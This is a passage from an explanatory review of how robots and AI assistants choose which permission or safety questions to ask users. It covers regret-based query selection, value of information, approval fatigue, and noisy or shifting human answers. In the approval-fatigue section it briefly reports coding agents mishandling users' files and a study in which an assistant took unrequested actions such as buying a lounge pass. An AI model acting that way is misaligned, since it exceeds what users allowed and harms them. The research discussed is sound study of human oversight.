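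Four features give 16 combinations of locked and free, but many of these have the same best plan. If the best plan with nothing locked crosses only the carpet, it is still the best plan when a box is locked. Skipping such cases leaves five planning problems to solve. In the worst case, the number of problems still doubles with each additional relevant feature.

Whether the robot needs to ask one question can also depend on the answer to another. Both routes that move a box go through the same door, so the robot has no reason to ask about the boxes unless it is allowed to open the door.

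### The best few questions

Even the relevant features may be too many to ask about. Zhang and colleagues consider a robot that already has a safe route and may interrupt its user once, to ask about at most *k* features. Let *u*(*Q*, *C*) be the value of the robot's best plan after it asks about the features in *Q*, if the features the user really allows are *C*. The robot may change only features that are in both sets, besides those it already knew were free. The maximum regret of *Q* is

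MR(*Q*) = max over *Q*′ and *C* of [*u*(*Q*′, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)],

where *Q*′ is any other query about *k* features. This is the most the robot could lose by asking *Q* instead of something else. The minimax-regret query is the one for which this loss is smallest.

Suppose the office robot's safe route takes 10 minutes. The trip would take 6 minutes if the robot crossed a rug, 4 if it moved a trolley, and 2 if it both crossed the rug and opened a door. The robot may ask about two of the three features.

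| Features in the query | Worst case | Time after this query | Time after the best other query | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug and door | Only the trolley is free | 10 min | 4 min | 6 min |
| Rug and trolley | Only the rug and door are free | 6 min | 2 min | 4 min |
| Door and trolley | Only the rug and door are free | 10 min | 2 min | 8 min |

The robot should ask about the rug and the trolley. A greedy method that starts from the quickest route would ask about the rug and the door instead, because that route needs both. Asking about those two might still be better on average if the owner hardly ever lets anyone move the trolley, because minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each case is.

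Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets in random places, over 1,500 trials. The robot started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a switch in the top right. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while every other square had a random penalty between 0 and 1, so permission to cross carpets could reduce the robot's total penalty. The left column and the top row never had carpets, which guaranteed one safe path.

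The method always found a minimax-regret query, and as *k* grew it did so much faster than checking every set of *k* relevant features. The greedy method did nearly as well when *k* was small, but fell behind as *k* grew. When the robot could ask about almost every carpet, even random choices worked well. Choosing carefully helped most when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The researchers also scored the queries by average regret, using various probabilities that a carpet was free. Their method still did better than the greedy one unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

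In another variation, the user might allow the robot to open a door only if it closed the door afterwards. With the greedy method, the robot used both of its questions on the same door, to find out whether it could leave the door open. That permission is worth little, because closing a door takes only one extra step. With the minimax method, the robot asked about the door and the carpet.

For large problems, the robot may have to approximate these calculations. A poor approximation can waste a question, but it does not make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only what the user has said it may change.

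### When no safe plan is known

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that doesn't yet know a safe plan for reaching its goal. The robot must either find one or prove that none exists and tell the user so. It starts with a probability that each feature is free, then asks about one feature at a time, aiming to ask as few questions as possible on average.

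In office terms, their example has two routes to a switch. Both go through the same door, then one crosses a rug and the other requires moving a box. The probability of permission is 0.5 for going through the door and 0.6 each for crossing the rug and moving the box.

It seems natural to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which here is the rug (or, equally, the box). If the rug is free, the robot still has to ask about the door, for a total of two questions. If the rug is locked, it asks about the box. Another no ends the search after two questions, but a yes means a third question, about the door. The average is

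0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24 questions.

Starting with the door is better. Half the time the answer is no, which rules out both routes at once. Otherwise the robot asks about the rug, and asks about the box only if the rug is locked. The average is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions.

To find good orders in larger problems, Zhang and colleagues treat the search as two set-cover problems, in which the aim is to choose as few items as possible so that every set on a list contains at least one of them. The first list contains the features each route needs, here {door, rug} and {door, box}. A locked feature rules out every route that needs it, so no safe plan exists if every set on this list contains a locked feature. The second list contains the smallest combinations of features that would block every route if they were all locked, here {door} and {rug, box}. A combination that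 includes a free feature can't block every route, so the robot has a safe plan once it has found a free feature in each combination.

The simpler of their two rules scores each question by the share of each list that the answer is expected to cover. A yes about the door breaks one of the two blockades and a no rules out both routes, so the door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The rug and the box each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door first.

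This rule can go wrong when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the rug and the box with probability 0.1 each, a safe route exists about 17% of the time. The rule still starts with the door, by 0.55 to 0.5, and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the rug and then the box takes only 2.09 on average, because those two answers usually prove that there is no safe route. The second rule finds this shorter order by estimating how many more questions each outcome would take and weighting the two estimates by how likely each outcome is.

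An existing theorem guarantees that choosing the question with the largest expected coverage is close to optimal when the robot knows in advance which list it can cover. The robot finds this out only once it has finished asking, and Zhang and colleagues have no such guarantee for their combined rules. They therefore tested both rules on grids with five random walls and 10 to 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each setting. Both needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule. The second rule came closer to the optimum but took slightly more computation. It also did best on a larger grid with 40 carpets.

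Simpler rules worked well in narrower conditions. A rule aimed only at finding a safe plan did well when most carpets were probably free, and one aimed only at proving that no safe plan existed did well when most carpets were probably locked.

Both papers assume that permissions are independent, so a yes about one box gives the robot no information about the next, although the two answers are often linked. They also assume that the robot has an accurate model of how its actions change the world and that the model includes the right features. If the model doesn't connect "the cat can get out" with any door, planning can't reveal that the door matters.

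### Relevance without a complete model

Language models acting as assistants usually have to build their model of the task from an incomplete description. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can still tell which facts matter. In each of its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, a simulated operator knew facts that were missing from the assistant's records. For each fact, a solver calculated the regret of the safest plan an assistant could make without knowing whether the fact was true. A regret of zero means the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true.

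A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In one task, the assistant chooses a blend of ingredients for candy. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the assistant has no reason to ask about it. It does have a reason to ask about the price of maltose, because correcting that price changes the best blend.

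The value of a question can also depend on earlier answers. In a task with two vehicles, knowing that the first must return by 10:00 matters a great deal to an assistant that knows only the records, with a regret of 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. The regret falls to 0.007 once the assistant knows the other hidden facts. A limit of 25 minutes per ride has no effect on its own, but its regret is 0.141 when the assistant knows the other facts.

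Tang and colleagues paired facts that changed the best plan with similar ones that did not, such as a return time for the second vehicle. Four leading language models uncovered only 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar ones that did not. When the models had all the facts from the start, they planned reasonably well, and their first plans were impossible to carry out on 5–28% of tasks. When facts were missing, this rose to 58–98%.

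### Questions people find easy

A relevant question can still be a burden if it is hard to answer. Cakmak and Thomaz first looked at what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve volunteers watched videos of four tabletop tasks, abstract versions of making a sandwich, sorting laundry, adding salt, and scooping and pouring. They had to ask at least three questions about each task before trying it themselves. On average, they asked about 41 questions in 25 minutes, far more than required.

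Of these questions, 82% were about some feature of the task in general, 14% asked whether an action was correct, and 4% requested a demonstration. Participants also strongly preferred questions with simple answers, and 81% of the questions could be answered yes or no. Participants were told not to ask what the tasks were for, since explaining this to a robot would be impossible. The study therefore cannot show how often people would ask for the reason behind a rule.

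In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. They guided its arm through each skill twice, and Simon then asked two scripted questions. Thirteen of the 18 thought the feature questions were the smartest. Ten found the label questions ("Can I pour cereal like this?") easiest to answer, five chose the feature questions and three chose the requests for a demonstration. The differences in ease were not statistically significant. Simon also asked each type of question about only one skill, so the skill itself may have influenced the ratings.

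| Type of question | Time for the robot to ask | Time for the person to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 17.4 s |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 16.7 s |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 31.4 s |

People answered the label questions quickly, but asking them took a long time because Simon had to act out the whole movement. The average answer time for feature questions fell to 4.1 seconds when people who had trouble understanding them were excluded.

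A quick yes may leave out an important condition. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then wrote on the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. Another could not give a plain answer about pouring from different heights because "it depended". Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should be able to interpret answers such as "sometimes". They also found in earlier work that people sometimes ignore a robot's question, particularly if they think it is a bad one.

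*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that looks for the situations where feedback would be most informative. It then chooses a form of question by weighing the information the answer would provide against the effort of answering and the chance of getting no answer.

### When to stop asking

A robot should keep asking as long as the loss it expects an answer to prevent is greater than the cost of the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to language models. The net value of a question *q* is

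NetVoI(*q*) = *V*_post(*q*) − *V*_now − *c*.

*V*_now is the expected value of the best action available without asking. *V*_post is the expected value of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, and *c* is the penalty for asking the question. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. It acts once no question has a net value above zero.

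Suppose the office robot can pass someone at 70 cm or take a detour that takes two minutes longer. It estimates an 80% chance that 70 cm is acceptable, and its designer counts an unacceptable pass as equal to 30 minutes of delay. Passing without asking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30, or 6 minutes, so if the robot doesn't ask, it should take the detour and lose 2 minutes. If it asks, it takes the detour only when the answer is no, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 minutes. Asking therefore saves 1.6 minutes on average, before counting the interruption. The robot should ask if the interruption counts as half a minute of delay, but not if it counts as three minutes. If the robot makes the same trip ten times a day, the answer saves an average of 16 minutes on the first day alone, so even a three-minute interruption is worthwhile.

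This rule can conflict with the cautious default. If the robot were 99% sure that 70 cm was acceptable, passing without asking would have an expected loss of only 0.3 minutes. An answer would then be worth 0.28 minutes, less than the half-minute interruption, so the robot would pass without permission. Under the default, the robot must take the detour unless it gets an answer, so the answer is worth 1.98 minutes and the robot asks. For a hard limit, the designer should therefore use the rule only to choose between asking and doing something known to be safe.

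A robot that considers one question at a time can also stop asking too soon. If a route requires permission for both a rug and a door, a yes about only one of them doesn't let the robot take the route. Under the cautious default, each question therefore has a value of zero, and the robot asks neither. The minimax-regret method avoids this by valuing several features together.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. In practice the model has to estimate all the probabilities itself, so the quality of its decision to stop depends on how accurate those estimates are.

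A fixed budget of interruptions may work better than a threshold on each question. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), assistants with a budget earned 3.0 to 4.2 more reward points than assistants with a threshold, at equal expected cost. But the threshold was on how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not on how much loss it would prevent, so the comparison does not show whether a budget beats the full rule. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds a third option, which is to act and let the user correct the result. That is reasonable for a draft email, but not when a robot could hit someone, because a later correction cannot undo the injury.

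### Approval fatigue

Treating every question as the same amount of effort assumes that people answer the hundredth question as carefully as the first. Coding agents, which use a language model to write software and run commands, provide some evidence about this. Many ask the user for permission before each action. These prompts are in effect membership queries, and some people answer hundreds of them in a session.

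Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. Because users approve most prompts, the average prompt yields little information. An answer that is yes 97% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, compared with 0.96 bits for one that is yes 61% of the time. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most commands are probably harmless.

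Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition can't fully explain the approvals, because most testers approved the command even at the start. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

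Developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The habit was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the others (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

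Some users turn the prompts off entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action, for instance by showing a short command that would run a long hidden script. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic interprets experienced users' reliance on automatic approval as a change of strategy, in which they stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

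The danger is that a learner will treat every approval as evidence about the limit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and recommend that permission systems not treat them as stable preferences. A version-space learner would be especially vulnerable because it cannot undo a careless approval.

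More general questions might reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

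The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Setting them also took time, so the time saved was small, and it could have been due to chance. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up, while the group that saw every action approved 40%. Overall, the group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions and the other group blocked about 60%.

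Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful. The experiment cannot show why, because the groups differed in several ways and Yan recruited some of the participants with rules later, without random assignment. But it does show that general questions are limited, because one answer can settle many cases only if the person is willing to commit to it, and most people preferred to decide case by case.

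### What demonstrations cost

A demonstration can take much more effort than an answer. In the experiment with Simon, giving a demonstration on request took about seven times as long as answering a label question. At 3.3 seconds per answer, the eight answers that locate the office limit would take 26 seconds, only slightly longer than one demonstration. The 70 or more labels that SABRE used in its small simulation would take about four minutes.

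These figures leave out the time it takes to ask. If the robot had to act out each case while the respondent watched, as Simon did, eight questions would take 139 seconds, while one demonstration would take 31. A tight demonstration could then be a faster way to find the limit, if the robot had a way to request one.

Demonstrations take much less of people's time when they record something people would have done anyway. The 139 passes needed to bring the expected gap below 1 cm take no extra time from people who are already walking to the printer, but staging them at 24 seconds each would take nearly an hour.

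Effort can also affect which cases people demonstrate. Cakmak and Thomaz had Simon ask about pouring cereal from an unusual but valid direction. None of the 18 people had demonstrated anything like it, probably because the arm was hard to guide into that position. Once Simon had shown them the movement, they could approve it in a few seconds.

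## How reliable answers are near the boundary

A learner that chooses its questions well soon reaches cases that people find hard to judge. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum discovered this in 1992, when they tried to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Their method, which Baum had devised, finds the boundary between two classes by taking an example from each and asking about mixtures of them. In earlier tests it had learned far more complicated functions than the theory guaranteed (Baum and Lang, 1990, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*), but it failed when people answered the questions. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that the learner would typically ask about a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people's answers were very inconsistent. They add that psychologists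 consider this normal, because people seldom have a fixed idea of exactly where a concept ends.

The office robot's questions also get harder to answer as the search goes on. When *t* is 60 cm, it starts with 100 and 50 cm, which are easy to judge, and ends with 59.4, 60.9 and 60.2 cm, which nobody watching a robot roll past could tell apart. Late in the search, the cases the robot cannot predict are mostly ones the respondent is unsure about too.

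### Asking the same question again

If the respondent has an independent 10% chance of getting each answer wrong, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A single mistake can make the limit badly wrong, because halving never goes back to the part of the range it has discarded. If the respondent wrongly rejects the first pass, at 100 cm, and answers the other seven questions correctly, the robot ends up with a limit of just over 100 cm. If the only mistake is accepting the second pass, at 50 cm, the robot settles on 50 cm and passes people 10 cm too close.

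The robot can reduce these errors by asking about each distance three times and going with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. All eight majority answers are then right about 80% of the time, but the robot has to ask 24 questions.

| Times the robot asks about each distance | Total questions | Chance that all eight verdicts are right |
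|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 43% |
| 3 | 24 | 80% |
| 5 | 40 | 93% |
| 7 | 56 | 98% |

A majority vote is as likely to accept an unsafe distance as to reject a safe one. A more cautious robot could permit a pass only when all three answers are yes. It would then accept an unsafe distance 0.1% of the time instead of 2.8%, but reject a safe one 27% of the time.

Repeating every question equally often is also wasteful, since some answers matter more than others. Horstein's probabilistic bisection gives every possible limit a probability and always asks about the median. If the robot starts with all limits from 0 to 2 metres equally likely and gets a yes at 100 cm, it lowers the combined probability of limits above 100 cm to 10%, rather than ruling them out, and gives the rest 90%. It then asks about the new median, 55.6 cm. After a no, the median moves up to about 80 cm. A wrong answer shifts the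 probabilities in the wrong direction, but later answers can shift them back.

A variant by Burnashev and Zigangirov is easier to analyse. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, give its guarantee. If the range contains *m* intervals and each answer is wrong with probability *ε*, the chance of choosing the wrong interval after *n* questions is at most

*m* (½ + √(*ε*(1 − *ε*)))ⁿ.

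At an error rate of 10%, the bracket equals 0.8, so each question cuts the bound by a fifth. With 200 intervals of 1 cm, 42 questions are enough for a 98% chance of success, compared with 56 for repeated halving. The error still falls exponentially, as it does when all the answers are correct.

People find it hard to choose questions this way themselves. In the alien-egg experiment by Castro and colleagues, students lost the benefit of picking their own eggs when 40% of the labels were wrong. Six other students saw the eggs that Burnashev and Zigangirov's method picked. When many labels were wrong, these students estimated the boundary better than those who picked their own eggs.

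### Mistakes that repeat themselves

Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent. Someone who pictures 50 cm as wider than it is will approve that distance every time, so three identical answers give the robot no more information than one. If all the errors are like this, 24 questions give the robot the same 43% chance of success as eight.

A mixture of the two kinds of error is more realistic. Suppose the respondent consistently misjudges 5% of distances, and random slips on the others bring the total error rate to 10%. Asking three times then gives a 62% chance that all eight verdicts are right. More repetitions cannot raise this above 66% (0.95⁸).

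Theorists call such errors persistent. A robot can work around them by asking about different cases whose correct answers are connected. If greater distance is always safer, a yes at 50 cm and a no at 55 cm cannot both be right. The robot can detect the error from this contradiction, and further questions about nearby distances can suggest which answer to distrust.

Angluin and colleagues study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which questions get bad answers and repeating a question always gets the same answer. Bad answers are "I don't know" in one model and wrong answers in the other. Both models limit the total size of the set of cases that can get bad answers. The learner can also make equivalence queries, which always get correct answers.

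Under these conditions, a learner can still efficiently identify some useful kinds of rule. One kind lists combinations of conditions, any of which makes a case unsafe, such as "a wet floor and a heavy load, or a crowded corridor and high speed". A counterexample from an equivalence query can expose an earlier mistake. For example, if the respondent said a wet floor was safe and a counterexample shows that it is unsafe, the learner knows the earlier answer was wrong. But this requires a source of counterexamples that never errs, which few offices have.

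Learning a rule can take far more questions when some answers are wrong than when they are missing. Angluin and colleagues construct a class of rules for which the number of questions needed with wrong answers exceeds any polynomial in the number needed when the respondent says "I don't know" instead. This is a reason to let people say they are unsure rather than make them choose between yes and no.

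In one version of their model, the learner may classify the "I don't know" cases either way, because if a person cannot tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the learner's choice does not matter. This is harder to accept for a safety limit, because a person who is unsure whether 58 cm is safe does not mean that either answer would do. Under the cautious default, the robot should treat "I don't know" as a no. It can then halve the range as before and find the shortest distance that gets a clear yes, still in eight questions. If the person is sure that distances above 70 cm are safe but unsure between 55 and 70, the robot keeps 70 cm away, which adds at most 15 cm of unnecessary clearance.

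Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, instead assume that respondents may answer wrongly or say "don't care" only near the boundary, and that the learner is never tested on cases there. With these assumptions, they extend Baum's method to regions bounded by two flat surfaces, even when answers near those surfaces are wrong. The assumption about test cases suits handwritten digits, because people rarely write blurs. It suits a robot less well, because the closest permitted pass is often the quickest, and a robot trying to save time will keep returning to the boundary.

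### Respondents who have not decided yet

Sometimes a person cannot answer because the question raises something they have never thought about. In *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. Most pages are easy to sort, but one that sells basketball jerseys is harder. Earlier experiments showed that people may put off such cases, see several similar ones, and then suddenly settle on a rule for all of them. Huang and colleagues call this moment an epiphany.

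In their model, the respondent at first says "I don't know" to every case in an unfamiliar region. Each new question about that region has a probability *β* of prompting a decision, after which the respondent answers correctly about the whole region. The learner follows Cohn and colleagues' rule of asking about cases on which the remaining candidates disagree, and makes no changes after an "I don't know".

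If *β* is 0.1, the decision takes an average of ten questions about the region. The proven upper limit on the extra questions caused by waiting is 3 ln(4/*δ*)/*β*, where *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure. For a *δ* of 5%, this is about 131 questions, well above the average. In the worst case, the learner may also have to learn the familiar region separately before the decision.

The effect of the wait depends on where the unfamiliar region is. Huang and colleagues simulated a search for a threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of extra questions rose almost in proportion to 1/*β* when the respondent was undecided about cases between 0.4 and 0.6. But *β* made no visible difference when the undecided cases lay between 0.7 and 0.9, because the learner soon inferred the answers there from other cases.

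They found the same pattern with handwritten digits. The learner had to separate 5s from all other digits, and the simulated respondent was at first undecided about one other digit. When that digit was 3, which looks like 5, and the respondent was slow to decide, choosing questions took as many labels as learning from random examples. When the digit was 1, choosing questions was always much better.

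In the office, someone might be undecided about whether the robot may pass a person carrying hot coffee. If most of the robot's trips are near the kitchen, it cannot avoid such cases. Huang and colleagues suggest showing the respondent a screenful of similar cases, which might prompt a decision sooner than asking about each case separately. Their model does not account for people changing their minds later.

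### When doubt grows towards the boundary

An error rate of 10% at every distance is unrealistic. Hardly anyone would misjudge a pass at 2 metres, while at 60.2 cm the answer may be close to a coin toss. Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, worked out how much this reduces the value of choosing questions. Let *η*(*x*) be the probability that the respondent says yes to case *x*, with the boundary at the point where it crosses ½. Near the boundary, they assume that

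|*η*(*x*) − ½| ≥ *c*|*x* − *t*|^(*κ* − 1),

where *c* is a positive constant and *κ* describes how the doubt grows. If *κ* is 1, the probability jumps at the boundary, as it does with a constant error rate. If *κ* is 2, it can pass through ½ in a straight line, which Castro and Nowak consider the most relevant case. Small errors in judging the distance would be enough to produce it. With larger values of *κ*, the answers are close to a coin toss over a wider range.

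The table shows how quickly the excess error can fall as the number of answers, *n*, grows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The excess error is how much more often the learned rule disagrees with the respondent's answers than the best possible rule does.

| *κ* | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponential | 1/*n* |
| 2 | 1/*n* | 1/*n*^(2/3) |
| 3 | 1/*n*^(3/4) | 1/*n*^(3/5) |
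| Very large | about 1/√*n* | about 1/√*n* |

Choosing questions is still better than asking random ones, but the advantage shrinks as *κ* grows and eventually disappears. When *κ* is 2, finding *t* ten times more precisely takes about 100 times as many chosen questions, or 1,000 times as many random ones. With perfect answers, repeatedly halving the range would take only three or four more questions.

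For example, suppose the chance of a yes is 50% at 60 cm and rises by one percentage point with every extra centimetre. At 70 cm it is 60%, and the robot needs about 70 independent answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time. At 61 cm it is 51%, and the robot needs about 6,800, roughly 100 times as many. A designer should therefore decide how much precision is worth the extra questions. A robot that keeps 80 cm away, where 70% of the answers are yes, avoids most of them.

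Castro and Nowak's method asks only about points on a grid, to keep most questions away from the boundary. One grid point might still fall almost exactly on the boundary, so the method uses three slightly shifted grids and gives each a third of the questions. At most one grid can have a point very close to the boundary, and the other two should agree. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that the method's gains come from an algorithm that needs to know certain features of the noise in advance. A robot that has just met its respondent would not know these features.

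The rates are slower for more complicated limits, but Castro and Nowak show that choosing questions still has an advantage. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) finds a weakness that remains when cases are spread fairly evenly. A learner can quickly stop asking about regions where the answer is clear. It should also stop asking about regions where both verdicts are almost equally good, but it has no effective way to recognise them. It may therefore keep asking about distances on which the respondent has no real view.

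### Respondents whose standards change

In all these models, the respondent has one standard and sometimes fails to apply it. A person's standard may also change while the robot is asking questions, which is called preference instability. Suppose the respondent starts with a limit of 60 cm, and the first four answers narrow the range to between 50 and 62.5 cm. The robot then startles them, and they now want 90 cm. They say no to the remaining four questions, and the robot settles on 62.5 cm, which is 27.5 cm too close. No answer contradicts another, because the robot never again asks about a distance above 62.5 cm. A question about a distance chosen at random between 0 and 2 metres would have about a one-in-seven chance of revealing the change.

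Vijay Keswani and colleagues simulated such respondents in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Each respondent scored cases as weighted sums of their features and used the scores to compare two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. The learner asked up to 50 questions, then predicted the respondent's choices on 1,000 new pairs. They compared random questions with two selection rules described earlier, BALD and asking about the pair nearest the current boundary, and averaged results over 50 simulated respondents for each setting.

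To test instability, they changed the respondent's weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some respondents dropped all features but one, others went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. Before the change, both selection rules always did better than random questions. Afterwards, the result depended on the number of features:

- With five features, BALD usually recovered. Even after a switch to entirely new weights, it was ahead of random questions again within 20 questions on average.
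- With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both selection rules often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

The selection rules work less well because they choose each question based on earlier answers, which are now out of date. Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding early answers or giving recent ones more weight. But a designer would have to know roughly when standards are likely to settle, and with only 50 answers, discarding some leaves little data to learn from.

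They also tested cases where the learner assumed a weighted sum but respondents decided in other ways. Some respondents used a short series of if-then rules. With few features, choosing questions was then about as good as asking at random, or worse. With many features, BALD was slightly better after 30 questions. Other respondents let the importance of one feature depend on another, for instance giving more weight to whether a patient had children if the patient was young. Choosing questions still helped when there were few such interactions. When respondents used features that were unavailable to the learner, both accuracy and the advantage of choosing questions fell with each missing feature.

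Finally, they added two kinds of randomness. Response noise adds a random amount to the difference between the two scores while the respondent's weights stay fixed, so the respondent often gets close comparisons wrong but rarely clear ones. BALD beat random questions even when this noise was strong, and at one fairly high level it was ahead after only 20 questions. The nearest-boundary rule beat random questions only when the noise was weak. With preference noise, the respondent draws slightly different weights for every question. Both selection rules were about as good as random questions at almost every level of this noise.

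Preference noise and response noise differ partly in scale. Preference noise changes the weights, and those changes are multiplied by the differences between the two cases. For random pairs with features scored from 1 to 10, this makes preference noise about four times as strong as response noise at the same nominal setting. It can also make answers unreliable when the two cases are very different, which would normally make them easy to compare. For a single distance, the two kinds of noise would look identical, because a limit that varies by 5 cm produces the same answers as a fixed limit and a 5 cm error in judging the passing distance.

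### What real respondents do

The simulations drew on *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked online volunteers to decide which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two experiments, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and elderly dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

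Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, on which more than 99% of all choices agreed. The other three divided people. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched that person's most common answer, so the lowest possible value is 50%. Average stability was over 99% for the obvious pairs and 86–88% for the divisive ones. Some people chose each patient in a pair equally often. Only five of the 52 people analysed never changed their answer to any pair.

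Carelessness does not seem to explain this. People had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. A learner might treat a slow answer as a sign that it may be unreliable, although the study did not test this.

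The stability of people's answers depended more on how close the decision was than on how many features differed between the patients. One obvious pair differed in five features, as all three divisive pairs did, but still got stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to score the patients. On the divisive pairs, the closer the two scores were, the less stable the person's answers tended to be (a correlation of 0.43). They point out that answers to difficult pairs reveal the most about where a person's boundary lies, so a learner cannot simply leave these pairs out.

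If the office robot's first five questions were as clear as the obvious pairs and its last three as hard as the divisive ones, all eight answers would match the person's usual verdicts about 63% of the time, compared with 43% for a constant error rate of 10%. The mistakes would also come late in the search, when they can shift the limit by only a few centimetres. But moral choices about strangers may be more or less stable than judgements of personal space, and the kidney choices were hypothetical.

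Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's standards changed between sessions by training a separate model on each session and comparing the models' predictions. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs, whereas models trained on the answers of an imaginary, perfectly consistent respondent agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide. But the imaginary respondent never wavered on close calls, and wavering alone could make the models differ even if the person's standard stayed the same.

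Selected questions cope much better with wavering than with a changing standard, so the choice of method depends partly on which is happening. Repeating a few questions on different days would help to tell them apart. Someone who says yes and no to 65 cm in an unpredictable order is probably wavering, while someone who says yes all week and no from then on has probably changed their standard. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeated questions for grave decisions, but think a single session may be enough when answers need to be only 80–90% stable.

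### A simulation in which noise favours chosen questions

Park and Collins (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, though they have so far tested their algorithm only on simulated users. It is meant to adjust assistive robots, such as powered leg braces, to what each user values. For each question, the user would try a new setting and say whether it was better or worse than the last one. The algorithm has to learn both how each setting affects the user's body and which effects the user prefers.

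They compared three ways of choosing the next setting. The first picks it at random. The second maximises mutual information, the quantity that BALD calculates. The third, Boundary Lookahead, predicts the possible results of trying each setting and how those results would change the algorithm's beliefs. It then picks the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about a set of cases near the current boundary, rather than about that one setting.

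With eight measured outcomes, the algorithm needed this many questions before it predicted 90% of the users' preferences correctly:

| Method | Questions |
|---|---|
| Random | 958 |
| Mutual information | 563 |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 |

Every method needed more questions when there was noise, but the relative advantage of the two selection rules also grew. Park and Collins attribute the larger advantage to the information calculation, which separates doubt that more answers can reduce from randomness that they cannot.

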